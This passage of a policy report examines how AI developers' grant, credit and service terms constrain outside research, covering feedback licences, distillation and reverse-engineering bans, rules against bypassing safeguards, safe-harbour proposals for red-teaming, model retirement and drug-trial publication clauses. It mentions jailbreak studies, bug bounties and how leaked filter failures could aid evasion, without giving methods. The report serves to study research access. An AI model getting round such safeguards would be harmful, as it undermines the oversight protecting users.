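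If the funder can declare a result too dangerous to release, it can use the exception to suppress the result. It would be safer to let the researchers or an independent reviewer decide, and to set a date for reconsidering the decision.

Open release can also spoil a test, because its questions and answers may end up in models' training data. Google.org's requirement that data be searchable by major search engines makes this more likely. In a two-year project, a test released after three months could become unreliable long before the team has finished using it.

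Researchers usually deal with models memorising public test questions by publishing some questions and holding back the rest. Google.org's conditions cover "any" intellectual property created with its money, so the hidden questions would also need an exception. An independent custodian could keep them and run the test on any model, including the funder's. This is less open than publishing every question, but more useful than a public test that new models have memorised.

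### Feedback licences

A feedback licence lets a company use what researchers tell it about its product. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to test forthcoming models, including o3-mini, for safety research only. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), testers are "not required to provide any feedback". If they do, OpenAI may use it "without restriction", which means it owes them no payment or credit.

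Companies have a good reason to ask for this licence, since an engineer who fixes a fault after reading a researcher's email shouldn't have to worry that the researcher will later claim a share of the product. The licence leaves researchers free to use their own ideas and does not itself stop them from publishing the same criticism.

The main weakness is that the terms don't define feedback. A bug report clearly counts, and a draft paper sent as a courtesy might too. If the study assistant team emailed all 200 conversations to demonstrate the fault, the developer could argue that it was free to train on them. The next version might then pass the team's test while still giving bad advice in conversations the team hadn't written. The team would do better to send a description and a few examples, and keep the rest until the developer agrees in writing to use them only for diagnosis.

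It matters that feedback is optional, because a programme that required detailed feedback and let the company use it freely would be getting consultancy in return for access alone. OpenAI's teen grants come closer to this, since the required final report may have to include recommendations for technology companies, though OpenAI does pay for that work.

Applicants can lose control of an idea just by applying. OpenAI's *Codex open source fund* offers software projects up to $25,000 in credits, but applicants must accept that OpenAI may independently develop or fund projects "similar to or identical to" theirs. This protects OpenAI against claims from applicants whose ideas it already had, but someone with a valuable unpublished idea would be wise to publish it, or seek advice on a patent, before applying.

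## Restrictions on using models, outputs and company data

A team that owns its results still has to follow the developer's ordinary service terms whenever it uses the model. These terms apply to almost any account, including one that runs on free credits, and developers wrote them mainly for businesses that build products. Some of what the terms forbid, such as trying to defeat a model's safeguards, is a normal part of AI safety research.

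Anthropic's Commercial Terms date from 17 June 2025 and were still in place on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 23 March. OpenAI has updated its Services Agreement since May 2025, but the main restrictions have probably survived, because its *Education Terms*, which it updated for teachers on 1 January 2026, contain very similar ones.

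### People and uses the terms exclude

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires a parent's consent for a study with teenagers. Google does not allow developers to use the Gemini API in any app "likely to be accessed by" people under 18, even with consent. A team that wanted 15-year-olds to try the same homework helper on both companies' models could therefore test only the OpenAI version. Adults could send both models messages written in a teenager's voice, but that would not show how real teenagers react to the answers.

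Google also bars customers from using the API in clinical practice or to give medical advice, which rules out trials where Gemini advises patients. OpenAI allows customers to process protected health information (patient data covered by American privacy law) only after they sign a separate healthcare addendum. A hospital team with an OpenAI mental health grant would need that addendum before sending patients' messages to the API.

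Gemini can base its answers on Google Search results, which Google calls grounding. Customers may not "cache, frame, syndicate, resell, analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" these answers. Read literally, this forbids studying how often they are wrong. Google probably wanted to stop companies from harvesting its search results, since its examples of violations include collecting links to build an index. But the terms make no exception for research, so a team would be safer getting written permission first.

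Publishing a model's output in a paper can also breach contract terms. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bar customers from disclosing a preview product's output to a third party without Google's written permission. Google exempts a list of models, which in April 2026 included Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ban matters mostly for less prominent products. Because the list changes, researchers need to check it.

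Neither OpenAI nor its customer may make a public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission each time. On a plain reading, this applies to a paper's acknowledgements, so "we thank OpenAI for API credits" needs permission. A grant agreement that lets the recipient mention the award would solve this, if it also covers the API account.

### Training one model on another's answers

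Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger model's answers so that it copies the larger one's behaviour. Researchers do this because they can examine the inside of their own small model but not the inside of ChatGPT. For example, a team might test whether a chatbot's habit of flattering users passes to models trained on its replies.

OpenAI's customers may not use its output to develop models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services", and Google has a similar ban. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that bars Anthropic's customers from using Claude "to train competing AI models" unless Anthropic approves. The wording of that clause has hardly changed since Anthropic's terms of May 2024.

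A small university model that nobody sells arguably doesn't compete with anything. The argument is weaker if the team posts the model online, where a business could use it instead of paying for the original, but posting it is the easiest way to let other researchers check the work.

OpenAI leaves some room for research. Its 2023 Business Terms let customers use output to train classifiers, models that sort text into categories, as long as they didn't distribute the classifiers. Under those terms, a team could have trained a detector for dangerous advice and reported its accuracy, but not given the detector to another laboratory. The May 2025 agreement also has a "Permitted Exception" to the training ban.

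Anthropic's help pages are stricter than its contract. The page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* tells customers that they need written permission to train or develop AI models with its services, whether or not the models compete with Claude. The contract, not the help page, binds the customer, but a researcher who relied on the difference would be taking a risk for little benefit when they could ask for permission.

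Anthropic explains that a copy of Claude may lack its safety controls and that the company can't monitor how people use it. It also doesn't want to help customers build rivals. The safety argument is good when someone deploys the copy, but much weaker when a laboratory keeps it offline and deletes it after the study. A university asking for permission could offer to meet those conditions.

The ban can also conflict with another funder's rules. Google.org requires some grantees to release their data for anyone to reuse. If one of these teams tests Claude and releases the transcripts, anyone can train on them, including Google. But Anthropic's terms forbid customers to "support any third party's attempt" to train a competing model. Publishing evidence for a paper probably doesn't count as support, but the team should ask both companies before it runs the experiment.

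### Model internals and large-scale testing

All three companies ban reverse engineering, or working out how a product is built by studying it from outside. Google's ban covers attempts to extract or replicate any part of the service, including the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Such bans protect trade secrets but also obstruct security research. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that made models reveal personal information from their training data or stole parts of a commercial model.

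Some of these attacks need no access to the company's computers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers could infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. If a university can do this through an API, a criminal or competitor probably can too, so the developer benefits when the university reports it.

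Automated testing is easier to arrange, but the results may not describe the product that people use. OpenAI's terms for teachers forbid extracting output from the service automatically. A researcher who wants thousands of answers normally has to use the API. In its publication policy, OpenAI reminds API users that they are "interacting with the raw model", whereas the ChatGPT app adds its own instructions and filters. If a team finds a high failure rate through the API, OpenAI can fairly reply that the rate would be different for teenagers using the app.

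OpenAI forbids customers to get around its rate limits, which cap how much they can use the service in a given time. Such limits can restrict how many tests a team runs, and fewer tests give less precise results. For the study assistant that failed in nine of 200 test conversations, the true failure rate could plausibly lie between 2.4% and 8.3%. With 90 failures in 2,000 conversations, the range narrows to 3.7% to 5.5%, which may be enough to show that a rival with a 7% failure rate is worse. A team limited to 100 conversations a day would need 20 days to collect the larger sample. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on released models may prevent statistically significant results. A higher limit costs a developer little, so a funded team should ask for one in its grant agreement.

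None of the three companies has a general ban on comparisons with rival products. The practical obstacles are the limits on volume, the rules on minors and Google's ban on analysing search-based answers.

Researchers should also check how a provider may use their test questions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on API customers' content under their standard business terms, though OpenAI's customers can opt in. Google uses prompts from the free tier of the Gemini API to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. Running a secret test on the free tier could therefore make it unreliable for testing future models. Google doesn't use prompts to improve its products if they come from paid use, or from any use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Elsewhere, a team needs an active billing account for its use to count as paid.

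### Testing safeguards

Testing whether a safeguard works requires trying to get past it, but OpenAI's and Google's customer terms restrict this. OpenAI's customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Google's customers may not attempt to bypass its safety features, so an unsuccessful attack is also a breach.

Google's general terms of service make an exception for its own authorised safety and bug testing programmes, according to ConductAtlas. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to get around its protections. A researcher outside those programmes who sent thousands of hostile prompts would be fairly easy to spot.

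The possible legal consequences are worse than losing an account. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement normally protects both sides from claims for lost profits and other indirect losses, but it doesn't protect a customer who has broken the usage restrictions. It also caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for wilful misconduct and a few other cases. Because a jailbreak study is deliberate, OpenAI could argue that the cap doesn't apply. OpenAI seems very unlikely to sue a professor over such a study, because the publicity would be terrible, but a university's lawyer might still advise against the project.

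OpenAI's publication policy doesn't remove this worry, because its vague warning about "appropriate actions" covers misuse and resistance to hostile inputs, which are among the topics the company most wants outsiders to study. OpenAI also asks researchers to report any security or safety problem immediately through its vulnerability disclosure programme.

A cautious researcher could report the flaw before publishing and leave the working prompts out of the paper, which is good practice anyway. They could also decide to study bias instead of jailbreaks, because papers on bias seem less likely to get their account suspended. That choice would deprive the public of research that OpenAI says it wants. OpenAI could prevent this with a sentence promising not to suspend anyone for publishing research done in good faith.

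The policy has no appeal route for a safety researcher whose account OpenAI suspends. OpenAI commits to help restore access once a customer has fixed the problem, which is useful to someone who broke a rule by mistake, but not to someone whose whole study breaks it. A suspended researcher can otherwise use only the general dispute procedure, which requires a form and up to 60 days of informal discussion before arbitration, and could easily run past a conference deadline.

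*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that few had adequate appeals processes. It recommended a faster route for researchers.

### OpenAI's early access terms

OpenAI offered safety researchers early access to o3-mini under one-page terms dated 20 December 2024. These terms added the following restrictions to the company's ordinary Business Terms.

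| OpenAI's restriction | Kind of study it obstructs |
|---|---|
| Safety research only | Comparing the model with a rival on exam questions |
| No sharing of access | A co-author elsewhere repeating the tests |
| No distillation | Copying the model's behaviour into a small model to examine it |
| No training on outputs | Building a detector for deceptive answers from real examples |
| No extraction of OpenAI's technology | Inferring the model's size from its outputs |
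| OpenAI may review prompts and completions | A blind test that the developer shouldn't see in advance |

OpenAI's training ban for the programme was stricter than its ordinary one. It covered any model, not just a competing one, and had no exception for classifiers, which safety researchers often build. The programme therefore prohibited a fairly normal method among the researchers it was meant for.

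OpenAI didn't define safety research. The term clearly covers testing whether the model could help a novice make a weapon. It probably should also cover testing whether the model gives worse legal advice to people who write in dialect, but a researcher would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

OpenAI reserved the right to review prompts and completions "to enforce these terms". Its staff could therefore read the test questions and see the model's failures before the researcher wrote up any findings. In practice this could work much like a notice right, except that it takes effect during the research. The stated purpose does limit the review, but the researcher cannot check whether anyone else at the company sees the results.

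These terms did not give OpenAI the right to approve papers, whereas its contract excerpts for paid testers did. Under the Business Terms, the researcher owned the outputs, but the confidentiality clause could still have covered what OpenAI told researchers privately about the model.

OpenAI has since replaced the Business Terms, and it is unclear whether the company still uses the early access terms. Anyone offered early access to a newer model should ask which terms apply and whether they allow classifiers.

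### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who break a rule in good faith and follow certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two for AI research. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue researchers who test its models responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that testing. Researchers need both, because a developer that makes only one of these promises could still either sue them or suspend their accounts halfway through an experiment.

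Longpre and colleagues argued that researcher access programmes are no substitute for independent access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on their study, called companies' practices at the time "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers had to either wait for programmes that didn't respond or risk losing their accounts.

In a 2025 paper on how outsiders should report flaws, Longpre and others called for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of harm and include legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system addresses a problem Carlini raised at the 2024 workshop, which is that a researcher who finds a flaw in a model that other companies build on may not know whom to tell.

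Deciding what counts as a flaw is also harder in AI systems than in ordinary software. A program that leaks passwords is plainly broken, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is biased. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a disclosure framework that includes a process for settling such disputes.

Developers have adopted parts of these ideas, mostly by authorising particular kinds of testing. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released, limited to topics such as chemical and biological weapons. Its *Usage Policy* also mentions verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which approved users can get adjusted safeguards.

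That is less than a general safe harbour. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical faults in the company's systems but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", subject to Anthropic's discretion. Someone who finds a security flaw in Anthropic's website therefore has clearer rules than someone who gets Claude to give dangerous advice. OpenAI's May 2025 restrictions make no exception for good-faith research, and Google's exception covers only testing it has authorised, so all three companies still decide which safeguards outsiders may test.

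### Telling researchers from attackers

Companies reply that they can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, since both send the same prompts. At the workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for showing which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in which areas. The risk grows with deeper access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and that leaked details of how safety filters fail would help others evade them.

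Attackers would also claim to be researchers, which is a strong objection to protecting the account of anyone who makes that claim. The objection is weaker if a university or another trusted body vouches for the person. Anthropic's verification programmes suggest that a developer can check people's identity and purpose when it wants to. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the tester needs, and logs of what each tester does. The main drawback of relying on institutions is that a talented amateur without one would be left out.

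The objection hardly applies to a legal safe harbour, because the company can decide afterwards whether someone reported the flaw and avoided harming anyone, so it doesn't need to identify researchers in advance. It could still suspend a suspicious account while it investigated. A developer unwilling to promise account protection could therefore offer legal protection straight away.

### Research on company usage data

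To answer some questions, such as how many teenagers ask a chatbot about self-harm and what it tells them, researchers need data that only the developer has. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six developers they reviewed shared any information about usage trends. Developers have since published more, but they usually keep control of the underlying conversations.

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on how people use ChatGPT for emotional support and how this affects them. OpenAI's team ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations. The MIT team ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 participants.

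In the first study, OpenAI held the data and ran the analysis, so outsiders could read about the method but not repeat it on the same conversations. In the trial, the university team could collect its own evidence from consenting participants. This made the trial much easier to check, but it was far smaller and could not show how ordinary users behave. Because the two methods complement each other well, a university offered usage data should consider asking for money to run its own study alongside.

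The choice of data can distort a result even when everyone is honest. Suppose a developer gives a team all 2,000 conversations in which a teenager explicitly mentions an eating disorder, and the chatbot gives harmful advice in 20 of them, or 1%. In another 8,000 conversations, the teenager only hints at the problem, for instance by writing that they skipped dinner again, and the chatbot gives harmful advice in 360. The true rate is 3.8%, but the team reports 1% because the search missed the harder cases.

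A contract can reduce this risk by letting the researchers write the selection rule themselves and test it on invented conversations before the company applies it to real ones. If privacy law or the company's promises to users prevent the researchers from seeing the messages, the researchers could supply the analysis code and have the company run it, or have an independent person watch the run. The contract should also let them state which data they asked for and didn't get. The company may need to check the results for personal information before they leave its systems, but it shouldn't use that check to remove an embarrassing percentage.

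Publishing summary data lets outsiders check only part of a company's research. Anthropic publishes such data for its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025 on how people use Claude for work. Outsiders can redo the calculations, but they can't check whether Anthropic's software sorted the original conversations correctly.

Researchers can also seek data without the developer's consent. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend collecting usage data from the public, for instance by asking people to donate it, although volunteers may differ from typical users. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks, which could include data on AI features built into those platforms. The campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used the Act to ask Microsoft for data that included public use of its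 Copilot assistant. Using such a legal right can be slow, but the company can't make access conditional on a research question that favors it.

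## Credits and model access that can expire or be withdrawn

A developer that gives a university $50,000 in credits still runs the service the study depends on, so it can end the study by closing an account or switching off a model, without having to recover any money. If the developer had paid in cash, the university could keep the study going even if the developer regretted the award.

Researchers have few rights over the credits they receive. Holders of OpenAI credits have no property right in them and can't transfer them, and OpenAI may cancel the balance if it suspends the account. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), customers who close their accounts lose any remaining credits, even ones they paid for. Both companies' credits normally expire after a year. The credits cover only model use, so a laboratory still needs money to pay staff, such as students who read the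 model's answers.

### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits to study the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society. The credits work on any of OpenAI's public models and expire after 12 months. OpenAI especially wants applications from early-stage researchers with little funding. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credits arrive about four to six weeks after each review ends, so someone who applies on 1 April might wait until August.

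Suppose a team is testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect, and each full run of the test costs $600. The award covers one run and leaves $400, which is not enough for a second. A journal's reviewers could fairly ask for a repeat, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

OpenAI won't top up or extend the award or reinstate expired credits, but a team can apply for a new award. If the team gets its credits in August 2026, finishes the first run in September and reapplies in October, it will hear after the December review and get the new credits in late January at the earliest. It would be much quicker for the team to pay the missing $200 itself. It could also have cut the test by a sixth before the first run, so that each run cost $500 and the award covered two, but cutting it after seeing the results would look like hiding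 the awkward questions.

Credits stay with the institution named in the application, so a postdoc who changes universities has to apply again. This is an odd rule for a programme aimed at early-stage researchers, who move most often.

The programme's other conditions are light. OpenAI's published description lists no requirement for a final report, interview or manuscript review, though the usage policies still apply. OpenAI invites researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre, but its publication policy contains no such invitation. OpenAI gives no deadline for deciding appeals, and an appeal is less likely to help someone who broke a policy on purpose to test a safeguard.

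### Anthropic's two credit programmes

Anthropic's AI for Science programme is far more generous, but its terms are much more demanding. Under its August 2026 rules, Anthropic chooses recipients at its sole discretion and can cancel the programme at any time. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, which Anthropic runs with its own tools. It may keep and analyse the interview transcripts and publish anonymised findings from them. The rules don't limit what the interviews may cover, so a laboratory that has found Claude inventing references could end up telling the company long before it publishes the finding. Recipients also grant the permanent publicity rights described earlier.

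Anthropic's terms offer weak remedies, capping its total liability at the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less. If it cancelled a laboratory's $50,000 award after $20,000 had been spent, the laboratory would lose $30,000 in credits and perhaps months of a postdoc's salary. The laboratory would already have waived any claim over the cancellation, and a successful claim on other grounds would bring it at most $1,000. OpenAI's cybersecurity grant terms set the cap at the grant's value or $50, whichever is greater, so a grantee with $50,000 could in principle recover all of it.

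Recipients of Anthropic's credits also waive injunctive relief, as far as the law allows. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, such as an order to restore an account until the dispute is settled. A restored account would help a researcher halfway through an experiment more than damages would.

Anthropic runs a separate External Researcher Access Program for AI safety and alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend). In 2025 it typically gave $1,000 in credits, sometimes more, according to *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published separate official rules for the program. Its ordinary credit terms and usage policy apply, so researchers have less paperwork but also less certainty about what Anthropic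 expects of them.

| | OpenAI Researcher Access | Anthropic External Researcher Access | Anthropic AI for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research supported | Risks and social effects of AI | AI safety and alignment | Science done with Claude |
| Usual maximum | $1,000 | $1,000, sometimes more (2025) | $50,000 per project |
| Applications reviewed | Four times a year | Monthly | Monthly |
| Credits expire | After 12 months | When the award specifies, otherwise after a year | After six months, under an earlier $20,000 maximum |

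The monthly reviews help, although Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* warns of thousands of applications a month. The difference in award size is more striking, since a biologist who uses Claude can get 50 times the usual award for a researcher who studies whether Claude is safe. Biology projects may need more computing, but large safety evaluations are expensive too.

### Who may end access, and on what grounds

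The early access terms that OpenAI wrote for safety researchers in December 2024 give it the most discretion to withdraw access. OpenAI may stop providing any feature "without prior notice" and doesn't need a reason. A company testing an unfinished model sometimes has to withdraw it quickly, but the terms would also allow OpenAI to cut off one researcher who had just found something embarrassing while everyone else kept their access.

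OpenAI's cybersecurity grant terms let it end a grantee's participation immediately for a material breach, to comply with the law or a government request, or if it decides that participation "exposes us or anyone else to risk of liability or harm". Read literally, the last ground also covers a grantee who finds a flaw that could get OpenAI sued, though the drafters probably had in mind one who attacks a stranger's network. Limiting it to unlawful or reckless conduct by the grantee would fix this. The terms don't require a grantee to repay money after termination, so a team with cash could finish its work, while a team with credits might have to stop.

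Automatic enforcement may end more projects than either clause. Anthropic explains on its AI for Science help page that it takes action when an organisation's prompts reach certain violation rates, with no exemption for red-teaming researchers. It also advises large research programmes to share a single account, so one student's jailbreak study could interrupt a colleague's work on proteins. A researcher planning such a study would be wise to ask Anthropic for a separate account first.

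Governments can also end access. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that users regained access the next day. The suspension affected paying customers as well as researchers with free credits. A contract can't prevent a suspension, but it can extend the researcher's deadlines when one happens.

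### Retired models and replication

Developers routinely switch off old models, and this affects far more studies than suspensions do. Requests to a retired model fail, so nobody outside the company can rerun a study on it to see whether the result holds.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. An older version promised at least six months, and Claude Opus 3 got roughly that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61 days before Anthropic retired it on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after its release. Peer review often takes longer than 61 days, so a reviewer's request for one more experiment could easily arrive after the model has been retired.

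OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down its main models, three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-5 and o3 shut down on 11 December 2026 after six months' notice. But on 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and it hasn't explained why they got less than GPT-5. If the team studying dialect had used GPT-4.1, its second award would arrive after the model had shut down.

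Model retirement is already a large problem in the medical literature. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, used an AI model to extract model names from the abstracts of papers listed in PubMed, a database of medical research. They found 8,931 uses of the 50 most popular models across 5,242 papers. In about 42% of these uses, the model had retired before the paper was published or was due to retire within two years of publication. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after it had retired.

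The true share is probably higher. GPT-4o, the second most popular model in the sample with 1,318 uses, had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled retirement dates in July, but OpenAI has since set one. The share would reach 56% if every GPT-4o paper fell within two years of that date, though some early papers fall outside that window. The version of GPT-4o that the team used to extract the names is also on OpenAI's January list.

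Researchers can lose access to models even faster when they use another company's hosting service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested models from several developers through one such service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the 15 models. Some of them, such as Google's Gemma 3, have downloadable weights (parameters), so a reader with suitable hardware could still run a copy, though perhaps not in exactly the form the service offered.

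That study survived in part because its authors had saved 293 raw outputs and could redo much of the analysis from them. Saving every answer, with its date and the model's full version name, is the easiest way for researchers to protect their work. Others can then check the scoring and the arithmetic, but not whether the model would give the same answers again.

Even a model that remains available can become harder to test. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero so that results are easier to repeat. Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, and its newer models accept only the default temperature, which isn't zero, through older versions too. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Since May 2026, organisations that had never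 used the platform have been unable to start, so they can't repeat a fine-tuning study there while the base model is still running. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute had listed an OpenAI fine-tuning service as a form of deeper access for safety researchers.

### Promises to keep old models

Anthropic openly acknowledges that when it retires a model, "Researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies." Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring a retired model back, but the promise does not guarantee that it will. Keeping models running is expensive, since the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer.

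The other step is an exception for researchers and users. Claude Opus 3 retired on 5 January 2026, but anyone can apply to use it through the API, and Anthropic intends to grant access "liberally", according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made no similar commitment for other models. It chose Opus 3 largely for its distinctive character and devoted users. Use in medical research would have favored Sonnet 3.5, which Wolfrath and colleagues found in 172 papers, compared with 70 for Opus 3.

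OpenAI offers no equivalent for researchers. It tells developers that they may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team. A $1,000 award is unlikely to buy much of this capacity. Researchers who used Claude through another company's cloud service may keep access slightly longer, because Amazon Bedrock and the version of Google Cloud's service that Google manages set their own retirement dates.

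Preserving a retired model's weights without giving researchers access also gives the developer an advantage in disputes over published results. If Anthropic doubts a published failure rate for a retired Claude model, it can restore the model and rerun the test privately, but the researchers can't. A modest remedy would be for the developer to promise to rerun published tests on the preserved model, at cost, for a few years after the paper appears, which would be much cheaper than keeping every model online.

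### Access that money can replace

Small credits are arguably the least restrictive support a developer can offer. A researcher who loses $1,000 in credits can buy the same access to the public model, so they don't need to soften a paper to keep the credits. Anthropic tells AI for Science applicants that they can buy credits while they wait for a decision. The same is true of subscriptions. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a programme that gives scientists and mathematicians a year of something close to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account. A mathematician who fell out with OpenAI would lose only about $2,400 of free use, provided that OpenAI still let them pay for an account.

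That proviso is the weak point in the argument, because cash can't replace credits if a developer suspends the researcher's account. Most laboratories also wouldn't consider $50,000 a small sum. Some public models restrict certain uses too. Anthropic blocks professional biology queries on its Fable models, and a biologist can't pay to remove the block. In August it was setting up an access programme with the US government for life scientists who need its stronger Mythos models.

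Access that the public doesn't have is even harder to replace. A tester who loses an unreleased model can often buy the finished version a few weeks later and so mainly loses time, though a warning may be most useful during those weeks. Testers who lose access to a helpful-only model or users' conversations can't get it elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't offer unreleased models through its External Researcher Access Program and reserves them for a very limited number of testing partnerships. Harrington and Vermeulen warned in 2024 that developers can use their control over access to favour research that is less commercially threatening.

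Companies can offer deeper access on decent terms. In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study their own questions using roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, through a tool that protects users' privacy. Anthropic limited its review rights to privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, confidential information and accuracy. The accuracy ground leaves room for argument, but these limits are much better than a general veto. They don't determine who will get access in future, though, and a team that wanted to study how the same users fared a year later would need Anthropic's permission again. Before starting such work, researchers should ask for a fixed access period that the company can shorten only on listed grounds, and for permission to keep the aggregate results if access ends early.

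## Evidence on whether contract terms suppress unfavourable findings

A company that can refuse permission for a paper, withhold the data or close a researcher's account can suppress an unfavourable finding. Most of the research on whether companies do so comes from medicine, where drug companies have for decades paid universities to run trials and ethics committees keep the paperwork. This research shows that restrictive clauses are common, but there is much less evidence that they changed what researchers published. There is almost no systematic evidence for AI.

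### Three effects that look alike

Company-funded studies tend to reach conclusions that suit the company. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, cites an analysis of randomised trials in which those with for-profit funding had 5.3 times the odds of recommending the experimental drug, after adjusting for how well the drug worked. If 20% of other trials recommended the drug, that ratio would mean about 57% of comparable company-funded trials did.

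At least three effects could produce such a gap. The company may choose researchers who already think well of its product (selection). Researchers who hope for another grant may describe ambiguous results favourably (leaning). A contract may also let the company stop, delay or alter a result (a clause effect).

Suppose two of 20 company-funded studies of a chatbot's medical advice report serious faults, compared with eight of 20 publicly funded studies. The company might have chosen researchers who already favoured its chatbot, or the researchers might have described serious faults as minor. The company might also have blocked publication of several damaging papers. Better publication clauses would help only in the last case.

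Research on social media companies shows how hard it is to separate the effects of contract terms from those of other industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, such as earlier funding, collaboration or employment. The ties came mostly from a small group of scientists with long-lasting industry relationships, and studies with ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-scale features. Companies may have chosen scientists with other interests, or the scientists may have avoided an awkward subject, and either could happen without a contract clause.

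### Publication rights in drug trials

Before a drug trial starts, the researchers send an ethics committee a written plan called a protocol, which often states who may publish the results. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006), the Danish version of a paper in JAMA, examined 44 protocols for trials that companies had initiated in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other constraints. The company could see the data as they accumulated in 16 trials, and in a further 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. A second set of 44 protocols, from 2004, had similar constraints.

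The study showed that companies could have prevented publication in half of the older trials, but it did not show that they had done so in any. According to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009), a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers' integrity and eventually formally accused them of scientific misconduct. The team had used Danish protocols because it could not get access to British ones.

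*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covers 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company could disapprove or at least review manuscripts.

The 86% (393 trials) includes both trials in which the company could block a paper and trials in which it could only comment on one, so it is not the share with a company veto. The team originally counted approval and review rights separately, but merged them because the wording in many protocols was too ambiguous.

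Kasenda and colleagues also searched for papers from the trials. They did not ask the researchers whether a company had actually constrained them, and concluded that they could not estimate how far the agreements caused changes, delays or non-publication. Their counts do allow a rough comparison.

| What the protocol stated | Trials | Trials with a published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Company could disapprove or review | 393 | 240 (61%) |
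| No constraint on publication | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| No agreement mentioned, or only a separate document | 215 | 120 (56%) |

The first group did not lag clearly behind the others, which suggests that companies did not routinely use these clauses to block papers. It did worse than the 39 unconstrained trials, but chance could easily explain a gap of that size in such a small group, and most of those 39 had academic rather than company sponsors. The trials with no accessible agreement did worst of all.

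Selective suppression would barely show up in these figures, though, because companies have no reason to block favourable papers. If they had blocked ten damaging papers among the 393 trials, the publication rate would have fallen by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to detect here, yet those ten papers might have mattered more than all the rest.

Readers of the published papers usually could not tell that a clause existed. Kasenda and colleagues could compare the protocol with the paper in 268 cases, and 197 of those papers did not mention the agreement. In another 25, a statement suggested that there were no constraints, but 18 of the 25 protocols contained some.

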